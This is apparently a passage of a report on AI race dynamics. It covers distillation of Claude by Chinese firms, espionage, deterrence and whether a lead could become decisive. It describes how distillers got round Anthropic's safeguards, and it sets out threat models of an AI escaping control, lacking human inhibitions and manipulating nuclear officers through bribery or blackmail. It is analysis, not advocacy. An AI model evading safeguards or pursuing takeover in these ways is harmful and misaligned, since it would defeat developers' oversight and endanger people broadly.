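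### Training on the leader's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A follower sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to respond the same way. The answers are more useful if they include the reasoning behind them. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It reported much larger numbers in September. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

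| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alibaba** | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| **Moonshot** | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| **DeepSeek** | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| **Zhipu** | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| **Xiaomi** | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

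At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day. At that rate, it would have passed the February total for all three companies in under a week.

Copying can also begin almost as soon as a new model appears, though training on the model's answers takes longer than collecting them. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank, cites a case in which MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

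It is harder to establish how much distillation helps. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it competes with the companies it accuses. The US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it considerably shortens development. SCSP is more careful, and notes that how much of the gain came from distillation, rather than the companies' own engineering, can't be determined from test scores.

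On Epoch AI's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from roughly 3 points in January 2025 to 9 that November. The agencies say distillation was already under way during that period. The gap might have grown more without it, but access to the leaders' answers was not enough to keep the followers from falling further behind.

Distillation also copies what a model does without revealing how its makers trained it. A model trained only on another's answers tends to approach the original without overtaking it, so distillation seems better suited to staying a few months behind than to taking the lead.

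### Attempts to stop distillation

Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, bans accounts and sometimes asks users to prove their identity. But when it banned a group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

Anthropic also tried to make the answers less useful by giving users a summary of Claude's reasoning and a coded reference to the full version. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. Anthropic has since added more protections. One stops new accounts from altering the earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

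The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could spoil the distillers' training data without alerting them, but honest customers who were wrongly suspected would also get worse answers.

Followers can buy answers that the leader's model gave to other people. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market in which resellers give Chinese users access to Claude at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. Middlemen have travelled to low-income countries and recruited people to complete identity checks in person. Uren expects American efforts to disrupt this market to have little effect, because so many ordinary users pay for the access.

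Some resellers in this market secretly substitute cheaper models for the ones their customers have paid for. A developer that buys the resulting conversations may be training on the answers of a model no better than its own.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as output from their own models, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. A researcher who tested either company's models through its online service could unknowingly have been testing Claude. Testing downloaded weights avoids this problem.

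### Using the leader's AI to build the next one

The economist Parker Whitfill has questioned whether self-improving AI would protect a lead. In his example, OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A follower with access to GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9, and would be ahead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

Followers have begun to use the leaders' models in this way. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and research new model designs. SenseTime, another Chinese company, had Claude write distillation software and start and monitor training runs. Neither company has taken the overall lead.

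With access to GPT-8, the follower would have the same AI researcher as OpenAI, but not the training methods, data and experimental results OpenAI had built up. It would also need enough chips to train GPT-9. With equal computing power, the follower might then work at about OpenAI's pace, but from a weaker starting position, so it would probably need more chips or better ideas to overtake OpenAI. Whitfill's argument is therefore a more convincing reason to expect a close race than to expect the follower to win.

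OpenAI could also keep GPT-8 to itself. In reply to Whitfill, others suggested that developers would use their best models internally and sell weaker or specialised models, or products made with AI. They could also limit how much outsiders use a model, so that no outsider could run a large research effort on it.

Withholding models gives a developer a larger lead when progress is faster. If a developer uses each model privately for three months and capability doubles once a year, its staff have AI about 1.2 times as capable as anything a follower can rent. If capability doubles every month, their AI is 8 times as capable. An advantage of that size may be worth more to the developer than three months of lost sales.

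Evidence from 2026 shows how hard it is for one developer to prevent copying alone. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, but Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had the same kind of hacking ability about five months later. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable, a generally available model with strong safeguards in that area. The safeguards spoiled the attempt, so Zhipu collected answers from another American company's top model and graded them with an older Claude model.

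Safeguards against hacking also don't stop followers from copying other skills. The US agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, according to the investor Tunguz, and the two models later scored only five points apart on Epoch AI's index, at 163 and 158.

The US government temporarily placed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, lifting them on 30 June. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively kept everyone from using the models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared sixteen days after the controls ended, so Moonshot must have collected its data before they began, found a way around them, or collected and used it within about two weeks.

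Nobody can distil a model that no outsider can use, so withholding a model completely should prevent copying until someone steals the weights. Withholding it partially works only if no competitor sells anything nearly as good. Currently one usually does, because the leading American companies are close in capability.

### Whether spies can keep up with faster research

In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo assumed that leaks and spying would become only slightly faster while research sped up 10 to 100 times. He reasoned that people, their institutions and the internet would stay much the same. He wasn't particularly confident about this, and noted that AI might make spying either easier or harder.

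Suppose a follower's spies deliver the leader's work six months late. The follower is then six months of progress behind. If research becomes ten times faster and the spies still take six months, the follower is behind by what would have been five years of progress at the old pace. To stay as close as before, it would have to cut the delay to about 18 days.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo still thought that slow leaks would help a leader, but he was no longer sure that they would outweigh the tendency of leads to shrink as shared progress speeds up.

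Some kinds of theft are already much faster than he assumed. In one break-in that Anthropic studied, criminals using AI went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A separate group of suspected Russian spies used agents to rewrite any hacking tools that security software detected until it no longer detected them.

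An AI developer expecting state-backed spies should be a harder target than the victims of these attacks, which included software providers. Developers can also use AI to defend themselves. But security at the leading companies may not be good enough. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, these companies avoid stronger protections because they would slow down the work, and their security experts assume that foreign spies have already got in. Kokotajlo came to think it highly plausible that China would steal a leading American model's weights.

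His 2019 claim therefore looks wrong for distillation and for many computer break-ins, where AI already does much of the work. It may still be right about recruiting insiders, since finding a suitable person and winning their trust takes time, and about turning stolen plans into working equipment, the step that delayed the Soviet atomic bomb.

A stolen model also loses value quickly when research is fast, because the leader soon has a much better one. The theft matters much more if the stolen model can do AI research, because it would then give a thief with enough chips much of the skill needed to build the next model.

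### How openness tightens the race

In his 2017 paper, Bostrom considers what would happen if developers promptly published all their code and scientific ideas. They would then differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would have AI close to the state of the art. This would make it less likely that a small group could monopolise the technology or that a singleton would form. Unwanted copying should narrow the gaps between developers in much the same way.

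Bostrom worries that a close race would make it harder to develop AI safely. If a leader needed six months after finishing a system to design and test its controls, a close rival might overtake it in that time. The leader could also lose its lead if the controls made its system run a hundred times slower. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

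Even if several projects finish close together, their AI systems won't necessarily keep one another in check. Developers that share code may build systems with the same flaws, so controls that fail on one system could also fail on the others.

Openness could help either small or large developers. If everyone works in secret, each group has to make all the necessary discoveries itself, so a group ten times as large might be a hundred times as likely to finish first. If everyone shares their work and only one idea is missing, the larger group might be only ten times as likely to finish first. Sharing therefore helps small groups if they already have enough computing power to use the idea. If computing power is scarce, openness favours the governments and companies that can afford the most of it.

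Today's reliance on enormous data centres makes it more likely that followers will struggle to copy the leader. Arbel and Tokson point out that a few technologies have stayed hard to copy for decades, including stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Making them requires costly factories and skills that people learn on the job. If AI methods spread within months while chipmaking stays hard to copy, a lead in computing power will probably last longer than a lead in ideas.

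## How large a gap is decisive, and whether rivals would let it grow

A leader that keeps its methods and chips to itself has a better AI system than its rivals. To dominate anyone, it must also use that system to build weapons, expand production or gain political control before its rivals can counter it.

### From better thinking to power

Bostrom names six skills that could give a superintelligent system power over others: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and producing wealth. Some of these take effect much faster than others. An attacker can use a hacking tool as soon as it works, whereas a new weapon has to be manufactured, and soldiers have to learn to use it.

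The political scientist James Fearon uses drone swarms as an example in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An AI system might have brilliant ideas for them, but people would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of details, first in industry and then in the armed forces. The people deciding these details would have conflicting interests and would withhold some of what they knew. Fearon may underrate how many of them the leading project could replace with AI, but even an automated factory takes time to build.

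How long the leader has depends on the time lag and on how quickly each side can build. Suppose a follower starts building a defence when its AI reaches the level at which the leader started building the weapon. The leader then has the weapon, while the follower has no defence, for a period of

window = time lag + follower's building time − leader's building time

With a time lag of six months, this gives:

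| Leader's time to build the weapon | Follower's time to build a defence | Window |
|---|---|---|
| **24 months** | 24 months | 6 months |
| **24 months** | 12 months | None; the defence is ready 6 months before the weapon |
| **1 month** | 12 months | 17 months |

In the first row, the building times cancel out, so the window is as long as the time lag, although the follower has two years to notice the weapon and react. In the second row, the leader has better AI throughout but never gets a chance to use that advantage. The third row resembles a software attack, where even a short lead could matter a great deal.

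The leader must also complete its attack within the window, and some rivals, such as nuclear powers, have a defence before the takeoff begins. So no single capability gap is decisive against everyone. Christiano's 10,000-fold figure applies to a small project that has to outproduce the world, while Kokotajlo's 30-year lead applies to a great power in a conventional war. A leader that only wanted to defeat a weak neighbour might need far less than either. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

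### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had a lead of 49 months in atomic bombs, which is long by the standards of AI. The US Department of Energy (1993) gives these figures for its stockpile:

| Year | Bombs | Total explosive power, in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| **1945** | 2 | 0.04 |
| **1946** | 9 | 0.18 |
| **1947** | 13 | 0.26 |
| **1948** | 50 | 1.25 |
| **1949** | 170 | 4.19 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, rising from 6 in 1945 to 235 in 1949. The department's figures are probably better, since they come from declassified government records. In both series, the United States added more than half of its 1949 stockpile during that year. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, so most of the American nuclear monopoly had passed before the stockpile reached half its 1949 size.

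In May 1949, Harmon, Rice and other American officers reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on what such a stockpile could do. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days, assuming that every bomb would reach its target. They concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently, and might kill 2.7 million people. It would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and most of the population would become more willing to fight. Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would weaken them later.

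The 1948 stockpile had too few bombs to drop one on each of those 70 areas. A participant in Grace's reading group added that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. So for most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States could not have dominated the Soviet Union quickly by bombing.

Bostrom suggests that the United States, while it had a nuclear monopoly, could have built bombs as fast as possible, then threatened or destroyed the industry behind any rival's nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated threatening or launching a first strike. The American stockpile kept growing after the monopoly ended and reached 841 bombs in 1952, when the Soviet Union had far fewer. The United States may have been closer to a decisive advantage then than during its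 monopoly.

The United States also had little will to use its advantage this way. In 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under an international agency. The plan would also have removed the great powers' vetoes at the United Nations on nuclear matters. Stalin expected to be outvoted and rejected the plan.

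The American nuclear monopoly is a weak example of a country declining to use a decisive advantage, because the United States never had an easy or reliable way to dominate. We can learn little from its restraint about what a leader would do if it could disarm everyone else without a war.

### A few hundred conquistadors

The Spanish conquests in the Americas seem to show that a gap need not be large to be decisive, since tiny forces brought down empires of millions within a few years. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that they make it more plausible that an AI system could take over the world with only a moderate advantage.

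Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By 1521, when he made the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards were around 1 per cent of his force. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor in an ambush and ruled through him for months.

Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons explain Cortés's conquest of Mexico. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and left, they probably would not have conquered it. He gives much of the credit to strategy and diplomacy, which the Spaniards had practised in earlier conquests. An AI system with a similar advantage in these skills might likewise win through human allies.

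The main objection is that disease helped the Spanish win. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much weight as military resources in the fall of Tenochtitlán. Before Pizarro arrived in Peru, smallpox had killed an emperor and his heir, and their deaths set off a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that the disease reached Tenochtitlán only after Cortés had fought his way out of the city, and that it also killed many of his allies.

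He also replies that a force outnumbered 10,000 to one would still face odds of 1,000 to one if disease removed 90 per cent of its enemy's strength. But the critics seem right that a count of the dead understates the damage, because an epidemic that kills rulers and commanders does more than reduce numbers. If it also made the survivors a tenth as effective, the odds would fall to 100 to one, and allies could make up the remaining difference.

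In Kokotajlo's third case, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. His opponents had gunpowder and sometimes more cannon than he did, and this time no epidemic weakened them. But he also had local allies, and taking ports is much easier than ruling empires.

These cases are good evidence that a small technological gap can be enough when the other side is divided, but they offer little evidence of how large a gap would be enough against opponents who expected an attack and worked together. The Spaniards also had far more time than an AI project with a six-month lead could count on. They did not fully control Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

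### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Even with less capable AI, a nuclear-armed rival could retaliate disastrously if the leader attacked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, therefore distinguish dominance below the nuclear level from a "strategic monopoly", in which the leader also no longer faces the threat of retaliation. They worry that AI could create such a monopoly, for example by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers or by greatly improving missile defences.

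Fearon thinks this very unlikely. The leader would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them, or intercept nearly all of them in flight. Destroying them before launch would require finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack.

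An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose a rival has 200 weapons, and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

0.99²⁰⁰ = 13 per cent

and on average two survive. If the leader's chance for each weapon rises to 99.9 per cent, its chance of destroying all 200 is still only 82 per cent. Real failures would not be independent. One mistaken assumption could spare a whole class of weapons, while one successful attack on the command system could disable many at once.

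That second possibility makes hacking the most serious threat to Fearon's argument, because hacking needs no fleet of new sensors or missiles. He answers that states can disconnect nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly, and can protect the remaining radio links with random codes printed on paper, which would keep working even if AI broke ordinary encryption. But disconnected systems can still be hacked. The Stuxnet malware reached Iranian centrifuges whose control computers had no internet connection. Fearon adds that disabling communications would probably work only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

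Perfect missile defence looks no easier to him. A rival could use decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs into the leader's country. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly in response to American missile defences.

Fearon allows one exception, which he considers fanciful. If AI could control the minds of a country's leaders or nuclear officers, he doesn't know what anyone could do. But AI might also weaken a deterrent, without removing it, through ordinary bribery, blackmail or deception of a few well-placed people.

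Nuclear weapons don't protect a country from every kind of pressure. Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A leader with superior AI might therefore win a dispute over something its nuclear-armed rival cared little about. But it could not safely invade that rival, just as the United States cannot safely invade North Korea, even though North Korea has only about 7 per cent as many people.

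His case is strongest when a human government is considering the attack and the target has a large, well-hidden arsenal. An AI system that had escaped human control might not care about losing cities. It would still need power stations and data centres, but threatening to destroy those might deter it less than threatening a government's people deters the government.

Fearon gives no date by which AI might overcome these obstacles, and his argument doesn't depend on one. The formula for the window suggests that an attack relying on new equipment would come slowly. If a leader took three years to build sensors that could find its rival's submarines and launchers, and a follower six months behind took one year to deploy decoys and new hiding places, the follower would be ready eighteen months before the leader. Hacking could come much sooner. Patell and Guest (2026) make a similar point about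 how much has to go right at once. On the whole, the sceptics have the better argument about attacks that need new equipment, but their argument about hacking has to assume that defenders who know about the danger will act on it in time.

### Sabotage before the gap opens

Rivals that expected to lose their deterrent would have reason to attack before they lost it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat could support a stable arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres if milder measures failed. States would expect this and so would not make the bid.

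For the same reason, they oppose an American project to build superintelligence modelled on the Manhattan Project. Its data centres would be too large to hide and easy to attack, and China would be unlikely to wait for the result without acting. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend AI deterrence against critics, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

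Even if that is true, a follower still has to decide when to act. Most of the gap in Bostrom's growth model opens in the last few weeks, so a follower that waits until it can clearly see the gap may act too late. One that acts earlier risks a war on weak evidence, perhaps over a project that was never going to pull away.

Sabotage may also achieve less than the attacker hopes. Under Forethought's median assumptions, a strike that destroyed half of the leader's research computing power would slow its software progress by only about a third:

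0.5^0.6 = 0.66

The leader could keep copies of its models elsewhere, so an attacker might have to strike repeatedly. A state already far behind would need to delay the leader long enough to catch up, and each new attack would make retaliation more likely.

The political scientist Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, describes three ways to prevent such attacks. A leader can protect or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rivals something that makes peace more attractive. The threat of retaliation is weak against a cyberattack that nobody can trace. The other two methods conflict, because a government that hides its data centres will find it harder to convince anyone that nothing dangerous is happening inside them.

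Mueller also stresses that governments act on what they believe. If Fearon is right, no AI system will make a disarming strike reliable, and a preventive attack would be a terrible mistake. But a government that was less sure of this might attack anyway.

### A race that gives rivals a reason to strike

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify racing are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack it before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited.

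The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman think that rivals failing to understand the stakes would contradict the case for racing, and that secrecy is unrealistic for a project that needs so many chips. If rivals think they can win, the race is close, so the United States might lose.

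They add that the leader could lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's army, and that whoever did control it would have enormous power at home. They conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to winning a race but will race if it expects the other to. These invented payoffs illustrate the idea:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
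|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*)

which simplifies to *p* > ½. Inspections could help by raising each side's confidence above that level. If winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, however, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and inspections would have to come with penalties.

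The argument depends on how much a government thinks victory is worth after allowing for war, loss of control and the danger to its own political system. Katzke and Futerman show convincingly that someone who expects a decisive advantage can't ignore how rivals would react, but not that every government would rank the outcomes as they do. People confident enough to start such a race may also be confident that they can control what they build.

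They are also optimistic about inspections, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Two other contributors to Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, think military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to secrets that states and companies want to keep. Leading companies now use closely related models to serve customers and to do AI research, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's view.

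### Coalitions and governments

Followers could also pool their research computing power. If five projects each had half as much as the leader, together they would have 2.5 times as much. Under Forethought's median assumptions, they would then improve their software about 1.7 times as fast as the leader from the same starting level, while each working alone would improve at about two-thirds of the leader's pace.

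They would have to share their best methods, though, and Bostrom expects this to be difficult. A country that thought it could succeed alone might refuse to join, and members might use what they learned from the joint project in secret projects of their own. During the Second World War, the United States shared its atomic work with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, another ally. In 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the Americans would not even share milking machines.

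Vaynman and Volpe propose a looser arrangement, a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members could exclude outsiders from valuable markets. The cartel might reduce fear of a sudden attack, but it would not by itself close a gap between members.

If the leader is a company, its own government may be the first to intervene. Bostrom thought a government would probably try to nationalise any project on its territory that it believed was close to a takeoff, and might try to steal or destroy one abroad. He was less sure that governments would notice in time, since intelligence agencies could miss a breakthrough and politicians could ignore their warnings. Governments are paying more attention now. In 2026 the American government placed temporary export controls on two of Anthropic's models, which fell far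 short of nationalisation but showed that it was willing to restrict a leading company.

Nationalisation would end a company's chance of dominating its own government, and it could widen the gap between countries. If a government merged three equal companies and gave the combined project all of their research computing power, software progress would become about 1.9 times as fast under the same assumptions. But researchers could resign, and officials could spend months deciding who was in charge while foreign rivals caught up.

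A government that took over the leading project could still be threatened by it, because the officials or executives who controlled the system might no longer depend on the soldiers and civil servants who can normally refuse an order. Katzke and Futerman regard this as a reason to avoid the race. It is also a reason for the rest of the government to insist on shared control before the system becomes powerful enough for those officials or executives to refuse it.

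### Using the lead or spending it

Even a project that could dominate everyone might decide not to. Bostrom gives several reasons to expect people to hesitate. Most people get less satisfaction from each addition to their wealth or territory, so they avoid huge gambles. A state would not normally risk everything for a 10 per cent chance of becoming ten times as large. People also follow moral rules, and they often cannot predict what would happen after they seized power.

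A group that seized power might later split, as Davidson's winning bloc might, so members who foresee this have a reason to defend the existing rules. A war for world domination would also be terribly destructive unless the leader's technology were so superior that it could disarm other countries with almost no harm.

An AI system might lack these inhibitions. One that valued each additional unit of territory equally would be indifferent to the gamble above, because a 10 per cent chance of ten times as much territory is worth, on average, what it already has. It would accept the gamble if the prize were eleven times its current territory. It might also predict the results of a takeover better than people could. And if its parts all had the same goals, none would have a reason to betray the others.

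Real AI systems may not resemble the single-minded agent Bostrom had in mind. Developers train today's models largely on human writing and try to give them human moral rules, which may make them more cautious. A large project would also run many copies of its AI, and these might not always cooperate. But Bostrom's argument depends only on the possibility that an AI system would lack human inhibitions, and nobody can yet rule that out. A small group of people with obedient AI would also escape some of the restraints he describes, because it would need fewer human accomplices.

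A leader might instead use its lead to work on safety. In Bostrom's twelve-month takeoff, a frontrunner six months ahead could pause for three months and still finish just as its follower reached the crossover. If it were two months ahead, a six-week pause would leave it with a lead of only two weeks.

A small test of this came in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

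Rivals could gain more during the waiting period as progress accelerated. If capability doubled every month, a rival that used its own new models immediately could become about 1.4 times as capable during those two weeks. The delay in training seems to set progress back by much less than its full length. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic would therefore keep almost all of any lead it has, but its safety researchers would gain only a few days before those capabilities arrived. A leader that wanted months for safety work would have to give up far more of its lead, and Anthropic has not yet shown that it would do so.
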